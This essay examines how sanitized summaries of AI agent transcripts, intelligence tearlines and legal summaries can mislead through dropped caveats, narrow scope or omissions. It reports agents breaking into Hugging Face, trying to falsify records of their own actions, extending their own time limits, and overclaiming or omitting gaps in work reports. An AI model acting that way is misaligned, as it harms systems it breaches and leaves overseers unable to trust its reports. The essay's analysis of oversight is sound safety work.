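# Sanitized Summaries of AI Agent Activity and the Risk of Misleading Redaction

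## What a sanitized summary is and how it can mislead

A sanitized summary is an account of a longer record, with the sensitive details deleted, paraphrased or put in more general terms. Intelligence agencies have long written such summaries so that police forces and others without clearance can use what the agencies know. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and outside investigators wrote them about AI agents. The difficulty in both fields is that readers have to make decisions based on the summary without being able to compare it with the full record, meaning everything the summary's author had to draw on. The originator, the body that owns the full record, decides what information from it may be released. For an AI agent, the originator is usually the company that ran it.

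### Agents, transcripts and the people who oversee them

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI model, which is a fixed set of network weights, from an AI agent, which is a model with tools it can use in some environment. While a chatbot mostly answers questions, an agent is given a goal to carry out. According to Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, the model interprets the goal and breaks it into steps, and an "action layer" carries them out by running code, editing files or logging into accounts. Because the user lets the agent decide how to do the work, nobody can tell from the instruction alone what the agent did.

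A transcript is the log of a single agent run. It contains the agent's instructions, its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers), every tool call, and the result of each call. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that an overseer would also have to follow the agent's plans and its exchanges with other agents, and that agents generate all this faster than people can meaningfully review it.

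Pilditch and colleagues examined one run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper from a brief. The run came to almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The main agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents, which accounted for 89% of the tokens. At roughly three English words for every four tokens, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about sixteen 40-hour weeks to read it all. Some agents run for days or weeks and generate billions of tokens. Reviewers' time cannot grow to match, a problem that Pilditch and colleagues call the human attention bottleneck.

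METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on a harder case. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had other AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents, which METR warns were often unreliable, wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis that the investigators could only spot-check.

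Nearly everyone therefore reads something shorter than the full record. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends that researchers read a sample of transcripts in full, skim the start and end of others, and look for oddities such as a run that succeeded in suspiciously few steps. A manager with a coding agent often reads only the message the agent writes when it stops. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested how far that message can be trusted. Agents built on twelve models were asked to review sets of files, all small enough for the models to take in. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the tool calls showed that the agent had received no lines from at least one file. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. An agent's report can therefore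 be misleading before anyone redacts it, and a company that sanitizes the report passes on the agent's errors.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large AI developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The public also gets summaries in the report that the developer publishes with each new frontier model.

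### What originators withhold, and why

The transcripts are long enough to justify a summary, but the reason to withhold the originals is that they are sensitive. The California law lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

Trade secrets appear throughout a transcript. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it removed some figures from METR's report, along with context about how it had trained and used the main model. It gave the same reason for limiting raw chain of thought. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public report. A rival might use such text to learn how a model works or to train its own model.

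Security detail is different because the transcript of a successful break-in also serves as instructions for the next one. Companies differ on how much of this detail to publish. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face printed specific lines of code in its own account of the attack, while OpenAI printed none.

Redaction can also protect other people's information. If an agent has worked in someone's mailbox or customer database, its transcript may contain some of that data, and privacy law may forbid the originator to share it. Third parties can also appear by name. METR left out some of the search terms that OpenAI had used to find relevant transcripts because they named outside services that nobody had yet publicly connected with the incident.

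These reasons do not all deserve the same weight. Almost anyone could do harm with an exploit that still works, while a trade secret matters mostly to its owner. Outsiders also have little means of telling whether a claimed trade secret is real or is just something embarrassing.

US intelligence agencies call the releasable part of a secret report a tearline. Aftergood (2012), in *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents*, explains that the agency holds back the most sensitive portions and the rest can be "torn off", literally or figuratively, for wide circulation. Under *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, a tearline gives the substance of the original report without its sources, methods or operational detail, and stays consistent with its facts and judgments. A tearline about an AI agent would tell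 the reader what the agent did and how sure the investigators are, but would leave out the working exploit and the customer's name. The parallel is imperfect because the directive does not explicitly extend to sharing with the public, as Aftergood observes, and the public is often the reader of an AI company's summary.

### Four ways to take something out

A marked deletion shows readers where text is missing, so they know where to ask questions. METR used square brackets to mark where OpenAI had cut the context about its model's training. The California Legislature similarly requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the concern behind the redaction permits, and to keep the missing text for five years.

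Readers can't question a deletion if nothing shows them it was made. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and much non-public information. METR let the companies redact or anonymize information that concerned them, and flagged a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR discloses that some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note. Instead of marking each removal, the report includes a redaction summary statement, which is a notice about whether redacted material mattered to the conclusions. METR could write one because it was a full-access reader, meaning someone outside the originator who has read most or all of the full record. Other readers have to rely on METR's judgment of what mattered.

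A paraphrase is meant to preserve the meaning of an agent's reasoning, but it loses the exact wording. In the Hugging Face report, METR put paraphrased reasoning in curly braces and added angle brackets where it was unsure what the original meant. The lost wording usually matters little, but it matters more when readers are judging whether an agent intended to deceive, because the evidence may be a single phrase.

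Generalization replaces a specific fact with a vaguer one. For example, METR describes the transcripts as "extremely long" and notes that OpenAI redacted some quantitative detail at that point. Readers seldom object to a generalization because it is nearly always true. The phrase "several systems", for instance, is accurate whether there were three systems or three hundred.

### How true sentences mislead

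Any of these methods can lead the reader to a wrong conclusion even if every sentence the editor writes is true. This can happen in at least five ways, and one summary can combine them.

A summary can leave out the words that tell a reader how sure the author is, such as "probably" or "we assess". Suppose an investigator writes that an agent probably copied no customer files, though two hours of logs are missing, and the summary reads "The agent copied no customer files." Even if that sentence is true, it makes the reader more certain than anyone who saw the evidence. An editor could distort a finding in METR's report in the same way. Its investigators found no case of an agent successfully altering its logs after the fact, but they would not rule it out, partly because agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure after the period under study. The first half of that finding would be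 accurate on its own, but more reassuring than the whole. To guard against this problem, Pilditch and colleagues designed their transcript-analysis software so that its reports must keep any confidence and agreement scores that accompany an AI judge's labels.

A summary can mislead by leaving out contrary evidence, even when what it says is true. "The experiment finished within its time limit" would be true of an agent that had first lengthened the limit. Passi and Singh describe a real attempt to do this by The AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI, which tried to edit its code to extend the time limit when it should have made the experiment faster. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a more ordinary case, in which an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to a shared repository and reported "Done." It had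 pushed to the wrong place, so the proposed change that the user was waiting for had not changed. The tests had passed, but that had no bearing on whether the user had received the work.

A summary can mislead by using a term with a narrower definition than the reader assumes. A reader may take "The company had no critical safety incidents this quarter" to mean that nothing went badly wrong, but California law recognizes four specific kinds of critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of them require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased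 catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face break-in qualified, and the state agreed. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reported that an emergency-services official told an August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". On the state's reading, OpenAI could have truthfully reported no critical safety incidents for the month in which its agents broke into another company. The official spoke sixteen days before METR published evidence that agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions. That evidence bears on the deception requirement, but whether the incident met the catastrophic-risk requirement would still have been open to argument.

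A summary's scope can exclude the worst events. "No agent reached a live system during the evaluation" is true even if an agent reached one an hour after the evaluation ended. OpenAI set the period for METR's investigation at June 26 to July 13, 2026. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after July 13, so both fell outside that period. The investigation also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. METR states these limits plainly near the front of its report, but someone who reads only a newspaper paragraph about the report may never learn of them.

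Finally, the reader may be unable to tell that anything is missing. From "The agent reviewed the payment code and found two faults", a reader can't tell that the agent opened only six of forty files. Smyth and colleagues classified incomplete runs as admissions if the agent disclosed the gap, omissions if it didn't mention the gap, and overclaims if it asserted a complete review. Omissions made up 27.5% of incomplete runs and overclaims 52.8%, but the mix varied a great deal by model. Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned in 54 of its 100 runs and overclaimed in 8, while Claude Opus 5 never left it unmentioned and overclaimed in 36. Somebody can check an overclaim against the log, but an omission leaves no statement to check, and people tend to find it only by comparing two accounts. Forlini did that with OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and noticed that it lacked the specific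 prompt OpenAI had given the agents. It also contained none of the agents' real messages, some of which OpenAI staff had already shown at a security conference.

### Summaries too thin to use

An editor trying to avoid these problems can cut so much that the summary is no longer useful, even if nothing misleading is left. California's mechanism for reporting a critical safety incident collects the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list what such a report would leave open about the Hugging Face case: how hard the test environment was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar incidents had come before. A regulator who read only that "an agent gained unauthorized access to an outside system and the developer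 has contained it" would know that something happened but have no basis for choosing between a phone call and a full investigation. Passi and Singh warn of the same problem inside companies, where a progress report can make someone appear to be supervising when they have no means of acting on it.

Each cut in a misleading summary may have been defensible on its own, so the number of redactions is a poor guide to quality. A summary that omits most of the detail can still serve a manager who only has to decide whether to switch an agent off, while omitting a single clause can lead a regulator to the wrong judgment. A better test is whether the summary is decision-preserving, meaning that its reader would make the same decision as someone who had read the full record. The remaining questions are when a sanitized summary meets that standard and how a reader who has never seen the record could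 tell.

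## The US rules for writing tearlines

US intelligence agencies have had written guidelines for tearlines since at least 2004. The guidelines cover in some detail how to write a tearline, but barely cover how to check one. The main set is Directive 209, issued in 2012 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies. Under its rule that tearlines "shall render facts and judgments consistent with the original reports," a tearline that described every event correctly but overstated the conclusion would be a violation. But ODNI doesn't define "consistent" or give a test for it, so an editor has to look for the meaning in three companion directives, 203, 206 and 208.

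### What an agency may leave out

A tearline is often still classified. ODNI asks for looser limits on who may read it than on the full report and, "when possible", a lower classification, so the tearline of a Top Secret report may be Secret. Agencies must attach a tearline to any report that contains threat information and is marked ORCON ("originator controlled"), which means that recipients need the originator's permission to pass it on. Exceptions include National Intelligence Estimates, the president's daily brief and finished assessments that draw on all sources, but recipients can still request tearlines for these.

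Agencies may exclude eight categories of information from a tearline:

- anything that identifies a source, and related operational details
- counterintelligence information
- information from a foreign government that has restricted its use
- information about covert action
- information from sensitive liaison sources, such as a friendly foreign service
- sensitive compartmented information, which only people cleared for a particular compartment may read
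- information that a court order bars from release
- anything else that the head of an agency exempts, if the Director of National Intelligence agrees beforehand

None of these categories depends on how much the reader needs the information. For example, a source's grudge against the person he accuses could count as identifying detail, and an agency could cut it even though it would change a reader's mind. The compartmented category is especially broad because it depends on how the agency handles the information, whatever its subject. Only the last category needs approval from outside the agency. ODNI doesn't require the agency to mark its cuts or tell readers whether the missing material mattered. The consistency rule is the reader's only protection when an agency removes only permitted material and the result still misleads.

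### Requests, refusals and appeals

Someone who needs a tearline that doesn't exist yet asks a designated contact at the originating agency and explains who will read it and why. The agency should generally answer a routine request within seven calendar days. It has 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or to the country, including its critical infrastructure. The requester must justify the urgency.

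The requester may also propose wording. ODNI tells the originator to try to accommodate it, but the originator must approve the final text. This arrangement is sensible because a police chief knows what officers have to decide, while the agency knows what the evidence supports and which words would expose a source. But a requester who hasn't read the report will tend to propose more definite wording than the evidence supports, and an agency with only a few hours left to respond may accept it.

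An agency that refuses must give its reasons within the same deadlines. The requester can appeal to the head of that agency or to a senior official the head appoints. The heads of intelligence agencies can take disputes they can't resolve to the Director of National Intelligence, but a county sheriff would need an agency head to take up the case. Requesters can appeal only a refusal. ODNI sets out no procedure for a recipient who has the tearline and suspects that it is misleading.

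A different procedure applies to some terrorism reports from sensitive sources. At an agency's request, the National Counterterrorism Center calls a meeting to draft the tearline. The requesting agency must first show the underlying intelligence to every other agency concerned, so people from outside the originating agency read the original and discuss the wording. But because they are there partly to protect their own sources, they may notice a dangerous detail sooner than a missing caveat.

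### Credibility labels and corrections

Agencies sometimes have to report a threat before anyone has evaluated it. If such a report identifies a specific US person, target, location or method of attack, the agency must issue an unclassified tearline that states how credible the source is. ODNI provides two labels, "undetermined" for when the agency has too little information to assess the source and "potentially credible" for when it has some basis for judging the source credible. The agency must also add whatever context about credibility it can give without revealing sources, methods or operations.

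Both labels rate the source rather than the story, and a reliable informant can repeat a false rumor. The scale is also very coarse. "Potentially credible" covers both an informant with ten years of accurate reports and one whose only previous tip checked out, and there is no label for a source whom the agency has reason to disbelieve. A reader could easily take "undetermined" to mean "doubtful", when it only means that the source's credibility is unknown. The sentence or two of context will usually be more useful than the label.

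If an agency changes its assessment of a source's credibility and context, it must tell the people who received the tearline "in a timely manner", a duty that summaries in other fields often lack. For example, if an informant admits to inventing a plot, a police department that has been guarding a building because of the informant's report should hear about it. But ODNI sets no deadline in days and doesn't make anyone responsible for telling a building manager to whom the police forwarded the warning. It is also unclear whether the duty applies when analysts change their conclusion for another reason, such as new evidence from a second source. Tearlines written for the public terrorism alert system must also include, when known, the period for which the content applies.

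### Keeping the uncertainty and the sourcing

ODNI's 2017 Directive 208, *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, has the strictest wording of the four on sanitized text. In a sanitized version and its original, "facts, judgments, confidence levels, and probabilistic language must be congruent." An editor who cuts "probably" breaks this rule. Dropping such words was one of the faults in the 2002 white paper on Iraq's weapons. To reduce the need for redaction, ODNI also recommends that analysts use the version at the lowest classification level when similar information of similar credibility exists at several levels.

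Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), makes it possible to check whether two expressions of probability match. Analysts must choose their terms from a fixed scale:

| Either term may be used | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost no chance / remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely / improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% |
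| likely / probable | 55–80% |
| very likely / highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% |

An editor can replace "likely" with "probable" without changing the meaning, but "expected" isn't on the scale and leaves readers to guess.

An analyst's confidence in a judgment describes how good the basis for it is, which is separate from how likely the event is. A forecaster with a century of records can have high confidence that the chance of rain is about even. To prevent confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. This is a good rule for the original report, but it makes a bad edit easier, because someone shortening the text can delete the sentence about confidence and the sentence about likelihood will still look complete.

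Analysts must also distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments, and acknowledge significant information that contradicts those judgments. If a tearline preserves that distinction, its reader can see that "two men bought a boat" is a report and "they plan an attack" is an inference. ODNI considers accuracy to include whether the customer gets the message the analyst meant to send, which is close to the decision-preserving standard.

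Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers how much readers learn about the sources of information. A source descriptor briefly describes what makes one source more or less believable, such as its access, motives, possible bias and track record. A source summary statement does the same for all the sources together and explains which ones matter most and where they conflict. Both can often stay in a sanitized version because they describe the quality of the sources and needn't reveal their identity.

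ODNI allows agencies to remove much of this information. Sanitized copies "should" keep their sourcing information, but the agency may alter it or, if necessary, remove it. Before a public release, the agency must remove it. The public therefore isn't told how good the sources are, although it has the fewest other ways to find out. The numbered source citations also go after the body of the report and before the tearline, so people who receive only the tearline don't get them.

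The four directives are also poorly matched in scope. Directives 203 and 208 apply to analytic products, and Directive 206 applies to a designated subset of them. Directive 209 requires automatic tearlines for threat reports, many of which contain little analysis, and exempts finished all-source assessments. The explicit rule about confidence language may therefore not apply to some reports that must have tearlines, though the two credibility labels partly fill this gap for unevaluated domestic threats.

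### An invented example

Suppose an agency has written this secret report about a fictional US port:

> A clerk for the Halvar Group, a smuggling ring, told us on March 3 that two members had bought a boat to carry explosives to the fuel pier at Port Ellery. The clerk heard this from a cousin. The clerk has reported accurately since 2019 but has never met the group's leaders. On March 5 we intercepted a call in which the two members discussed a boat but not its purpose. A partner service searched sales records abroad and found no sign of the purchase. We assess that the group is likely to attack the pier this month. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests mainly on one secondhand account.

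Below the line, the agency could write:

> A source reported secondhand that members of a criminal group had bought a boat to carry explosives to the fuel pier at Port Ellery. The source has a record of accurate reporting but no direct access to the group's leaders. Other information supports part of this account but does not show what the boat is for. A search for evidence of the purchase found none. We assess that the group is likely to attack the pier this month. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests mainly on one secondhand account.

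| Above the line | Below the line | What the change protects |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk who has reported since 2019 | A source with a record of accurate reporting | The clerk, whom the group could identify by job and length of service |
| Heard it from a cousin | A secondhand account | The clerk and the cousin |
| March 3 and March 5 | No dates | The clerk and the interception, since members may remember who knew what on a given day |
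| An intercepted call | Other information | The agency's ability to listen to the group's calls |
| A partner service searched sales records abroad | A search | The relationship with the foreign service |
| The Halvar Group, a smuggling ring | A criminal group | The fact that the agency is watching this group |

The editor left the last two sentences unchanged because they reveal nothing about the sources beyond what the tearline already discloses. The editor also kept the failed search, which is the main evidence against the plot.

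Without the group's name, the harbor police can't look for its members, so they might reasonably ask for it. Whether to mention the boat is a harder decision. If only four people knew about it, mentioning it could expose the clerk, but the police need to know which direction to watch. The police might propose "a possible attack from the water", which would be enough to plan patrols and slightly safer for the clerk. The agency would have to decide whether that wording was safe enough.

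A hurried editor might instead write, "A criminal group plans to attack the fuel pier at Port Ellery by boat this month." That sentence protects every source at least as well as the longer version, but it states a shaky inference as fact. A harbormaster who read it might close the pier for a month, when the full report would justify only extra patrols. The sentence plainly fails the test in Directive 208 because it omits both the likelihood and the low confidence, though the editor might argue that it is "consistent" with the original under Directive 209.

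If the agency had sent out the clerk's story before analysts evaluated it, the tearline would have needed a credibility label. The clerk's record would have justified "potentially credible". The same story from an anonymous caller would have been labeled "undetermined", unless the agency had another reason to believe the caller.

### Whether the rules still apply

All four directives remain on ODNI's list of current policies, with a notice that they are "under review for compliance with Executive direction". The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, an independent dated list, shows no replacement for the 2012 text of Directive 209. That text still refers to Directive 208 by the title of its 2008 version, which the 2017 version replaced. ODNI has made technical amendments to Directive 203, one in 2022 about its ombuds (an official who hears complaints about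 analysis) and a later one requiring annual training. In December 2024, it added a standard to Directive 206 on citing public and commercially available information.

The review could still change any of this. ODNI has also been in upheaval. In June, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the acting director had removed about 50 staff in less than a week.

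There may be more detailed guidance on tearlines that isn't public. In 2017, ODNI ordered one of its officials to create standards or guidelines for producing tearlines. The Federation of American Scientists lists no such standard, but its list covers only documents that have become public.

### Who checks a tearline

Directive 209 requires consistency but does not assign anyone independent to check it. The agency that writes the tearline also holds the original, decides what to cut, approves any wording a requester proposes and hears the first appeal. Even if the agency does all of this scrupulously, a recipient cannot verify it.

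ODNI's companion directives require regular reviews of analytic products and let an ombuds, who must operate independently, look into complaints of bias or poor method. An analyst who thought an editor had distorted a judgment could complain, though usually only after trying their own agency's procedures. The ombuds's listed duties concern analysts, not the police officers and port managers who receive tearlines. The reviews assess products against analytic standards, which don't include comparing a sanitized version with its original.

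Agencies' reports about their own compliance may be unreliable. The Intelligence Community inspector general's *Evaluation of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence* (2014) compared agencies' reports on their handling of classified information with the findings of six internal inspections. For 2012, every agency reported that it had a self-inspection program, but none of the six programs that inspectors examined fully complied with the rules. The questionnaire had asked only whether a program existed, and ODNI did not independently validate the answers. The following year, officials dropped most of the questions because agencies kept reporting full compliance, which gave leaders almost nothing to act on.

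IC IG also read 200 intelligence products and 66 pieces of official correspondence and found that fewer than 10% fully complied with the rules on classification markings. The inspectors chose the documents by judgment, so the figure isn't an error rate for all agencies, and many of the errors were clerical. But some identical passages were marked Top Secret in one document and Secret in another, so an editor who relies on the markings could cut a sentence from one tearline and keep it in another.

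Inspectors have paid more attention to whether information reaches people than to whether it is still accurate when it does. The *Review of Domestic Sharing of Counterterrorism Information* (2017), by the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community, DHS and DOJ, drew on interviews with more than 450 people and made 23 recommendations. Its executive summary discusses strategy, staffing and access to classified systems, but not the accuracy of tearlines.

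The most relevant recent evidence comes from cybersecurity. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) combines the work of seven inspectors general on threat information that federal bodies shared in 2023 and 2024. Overall, they found that policies were sufficient and sharing had improved. But the Treasury complained that information from other agencies was typically classified, which made it much less useful, and often arrived without any context after declassification. The Commerce Department said many of the warnings it received through an automated system lacked the detail needed to tell whether they were still relevant. The Defense Intelligence Agency reported that it couldn't act on information it received in May 2023 because the information was inaccurate.

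These complaints are consistent with summaries being too thin to use, but they don't show that sanitizing caused the problem. Some of the information was never classified, and the inaccurate item may have been wrong in the original. The favorable overall finding also doesn't mean that sanitized versions matched their originals. IC OIG counted sharing as "adequate" if the information was relevant, meaningful and secure, and a warning could meet all three conditions even if sanitizing had removed its caveats.

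According to IC OIG, one Treasury office verifies cyber intelligence before another rewrites it in unclassified form for banks. The check can therefore catch errors in the original report, but not those introduced in the rewriting.

No published review appears to have compared a sample of tearlines with their originals. The material for such a review should exist, because ODNI requires agencies to keep every product covered by Directive 206 along with its sanitized and tearline versions. An inspector general with the right clearances could sample a hundred pairs and compare the tearline with the original in each.

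## Legal tests of redacted and summarized accounts

In some US criminal cases, a judge reads both the secret documents and the summary that prosecutors want to hand over in their place, then decides whether the summary is good enough. Nobody seems to have published a comparison like this for tearlines. Most other law on misleading accounts does not rely on someone who reads both versions, and neither do the state AI laws passed since 2025.

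### Summaries of secret evidence in criminal trials

Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) in 1980 to deal with prosecutions that involve secrets. Section 6(c), as printed in the U.S. Code's *Classified Information Procedures Act* (2010), lets the government ask to replace classified information that a judge has ruled the defense may use. The substitute can be a summary or a statement admitting the facts that the information would tend to prove. The judge must allow it if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the original would.

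This test depends on what the reader can do with the summary, so it is a version of the decision-preserving standard for one reader with a known purpose. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text wrote that a substitute didn't need "precise, concrete equivalence" with the original, and that a defendant might lose some insignificant tactical advantages.

If the judge rejects the summary, the government can still keep the information secret by having the attorney general formally object to disclosure. The judge must then forbid the defendant to reveal the information and, as a rule, dismiss the charges. A judge who thinks dismissal would be unjust can instead dismiss only some of the counts, decide a disputed issue against the government or strike a witness's testimony. Before any of these sanctions takes effect, the government may appeal and, if it loses, withdraw its objection.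 Prosecutors therefore have a strong reason to write an adequate summary, while agencies that write tearlines have no comparable reason to write good ones.

In *United States v. Sedaghaty* (2013), two judges on a three-member federal appeals panel disagreed about a summary that the trial judge had accepted. McKeown wrote for the majority, and Tallman dissented in part. The defendant, Pirouz Sedaghaty, was an Oregon arborist who had helped found the US branch of a Saudi charity. Prosecutors said he had falsified the charity's tax return to hide a $150,000 donation meant for fighters in Chechnya. He blamed his accountant for the errors and said he had wanted to help refugees.

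The government admitted before trial that it held classified information helpful to the defense, and it offered a two-sentence summary. In the first sentence, the government wrote that it had "obtained information" that a man working for the charity was responsible for passing its money, including money from the US branch, to a representative of someone prosecutors linked to the fighters. In the second, it wrote that the man "has claimed" that the money was for needy families. McKeown observed that the wording presented the damaging part as fact and cast doubt on the helpful part.

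Sedaghaty's lawyers asked for "an uneditorialized summary" or the documents themselves. Prosecutors wouldn't revise the text, telling the judge "it's either all or nothing", and the defense decided not to use the summary. The majority held that the summary failed the test. McKeown thought the slanted wording might not have been enough to reject it, but the summary had a worse fault: it left out other information that would have helped Sedaghaty, along with crucial context for what it did include.

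Tallman thought the defense had given up its objection. McKeown replied that the lawyers had objected repeatedly, and that nobody could expect them to offer better wording when they hadn't seen the documents. A police chief who proposes wording for a tearline also has to do so without seeing the underlying documents.

The panel ordered a new trial, though the summary was only one of the reasons. Prosecutors had also failed to disclose evidence about FBI payments that could have discredited a key witness, and agents had seized material well beyond what their warrant allowed.

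The case is somewhat discouraging about how much a good standard can achieve. The trial judge and the appeals judges had access to the same secret material and applied the same test, but reached opposite conclusions. McKeown saw no sign of bad faith and called the trial judge's review of the classified material meticulous, but she thought the government had looked "with tunnel vision" at the issues it believed were relevant. The panel ruled in August 2013, three years after Sedaghaty's lawyers objected. Outsiders can't check the ruling because the panel put its detailed comparison in a classified opinion.

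In the case, the defense privately gave the court an outline of its theory so the judges would know what kind of information might help the defense. Someone checking a summary of an AI agent's activity could easily do something similar by asking the regulator which decision it has to make and what might change its mind.

Summaries can meet the legal standard. McKeown cited *United States v. Rezaq*, a 1998 case in which another appeals court approved substitutes because they omitted nothing that might have helped the defense.

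### Silence and half-truths

US securities law protects investors mainly through the threat of a later lawsuit, not by having a judge read a company's files for them. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5(b), a company may not make an untrue statement of a material fact (roughly, one important to a reasonable investor) in connection with the sale of securities. It also may not leave out a material fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading.

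The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) concerned a company's silence. Macquarie owned a business that stored bulk liquids, including a fuel oil that typically contains about 3% sulfur. In 2016, the UN's shipping agency adopted a rule capping the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie had broken Rule 10b-5(b) simply by failing to disclose a trend that a separate SEC regulation required it to disclose.

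The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It distinguished a pure omission, in which a speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no special meaning, from a half-truth, a true statement that leaves out critical qualifying information. Of the two, Rule 10b-5(b) covers only half-truths, so an investor must identify a statement that the missing fact made misleading. The SEC can still punish companies that ignore its disclosure requirements. Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 also creates liability for leaving a required fact out of a registration statement, which a company files before it offers securities to the public.

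By this reasoning, an AI company that publishes nothing about an agent's work has made a pure omission. If it publishes "The agent passed 225 tests and pushed its changes" but leaves out that the changes went to the wrong place, it has told a half-truth. Nearly every sanitized summary makes a statement, so the half-truth rule suits summaries fairly well. But the National Law Review noted that the court did not clarify when an omission makes a statement misleading, which is what an editor most needs to know.

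The distinction also gives an editor a reason to cut more. An editor who mentions an incident but omits the worst part takes a legal risk that they might avoid by leaving out the whole subject. A list of required contents, like the one behind section 11(a), removes that advantage because leaving out a required subject is also a violation.

### Barr's letter and the Mueller report

On March 22, 2019, Special Counsel Robert Mueller gave Attorney General William Barr a 381-page report on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election and on whether President Trump had obstructed the investigation. Two days later, Barr released a letter to Congress giving what he called the report's principal conclusions. Mueller complained within days that the letter "did not fully capture the context, nature, and substance" of his office's work. Barr answered that he had summarized only the bottom line.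 The public could not judge who was right until April 18, when the Justice Department released a redacted version.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, the journalist Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed sued for the full text of the Mueller report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets agencies withhold only information that fits a listed exemption. In March 2020, Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared Barr's public statements with the redacted report in his opinion in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Justice*. Walton agreed with Mueller and concluded that Barr had distorted the findings.

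On Russia, Barr wrote that the investigation had not found that the Trump campaign "conspired or coordinated" with the Russian government. Walton objected that Barr had left out multiple contacts Mueller found between campaign officials and people with ties to that government. Mueller had also defined "coordinated" narrowly, as a tacit or express agreement, which excluded cases where two sides merely responded to each other's actions.

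Barr reported that Mueller had chosen not to make a traditional prosecutorial judgment on obstruction, but he didn't give Mueller's reasons. Mueller had accepted the Justice Department's view that prosecutors can't indict a sitting president, and he thought it unfair to accuse someone who couldn't be tried at the time. Mueller also said that if he had been confident that the president clearly did not obstruct justice, he would have said so. Someone who read only Barr's letter could easily suppose that the evidence was too evenly balanced for Mueller to decide, but the report shows that he had ruled out concluding that the president committed a crime before he weighed the evidence.

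Walton overstated his case in places, since Barr had given Mueller's definition of coordination in a footnote and had quoted Mueller's line that the report "does not exonerate" the president. Barr's omission of Mueller's reasons is a better example of a misleading cut than his handling of the definition.

Walton could find all this without seeing the redacted text. He demanded the full report because he no longer trusted Barr's account of the redactions. Barr had told Congress that the department would redact only what the law or compelling interests required, and the department later claimed that every redaction fit a FOIA exemption. Judges often accept an agency's sworn description of what it has withheld, but Walton did not, because the redactions the department defended in court matched the ones made under Barr's guidance. Under an earlier appeals ruling, a judge's "uneasiness" is enough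 to justify inspecting the documents, without a finding of bad faith.

The department handed over the unredacted report on March 30, 2020. Walton sent it a spreadsheet of questions about particular redactions, read its written answers and questioned its lawyers in a closed hearing. The department had released a substantial amount of what it had withheld by the time he issued his second opinion in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Justice*, on September 30.

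Walton upheld most of the remaining categories of redaction, which protected grand jury material, intelligence sources and methods, personal privacy, current law enforcement proceedings and investigative techniques. He rejected the redactions made under Exemption 5, which covers deliberations before a decision. The department had used it to withhold the names of certain people Mueller did not charge and his explanations for not charging them. Those decisions were already final when Mueller explained them, so Walton ordered the department to release the passages unless another exemption covered them.

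Barr's summary was misleading, but the redactions that followed were mostly lawful. A summary can therefore distort a report even when its author had good legal grounds for withholding nearly everything that stayed secret. Lawful deletions can also mislead readers when taken together. Walton's review would not have detected this, because under FOIA he had to decide only whether each deletion fit an exemption.

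### What AI laws require of a redacted document

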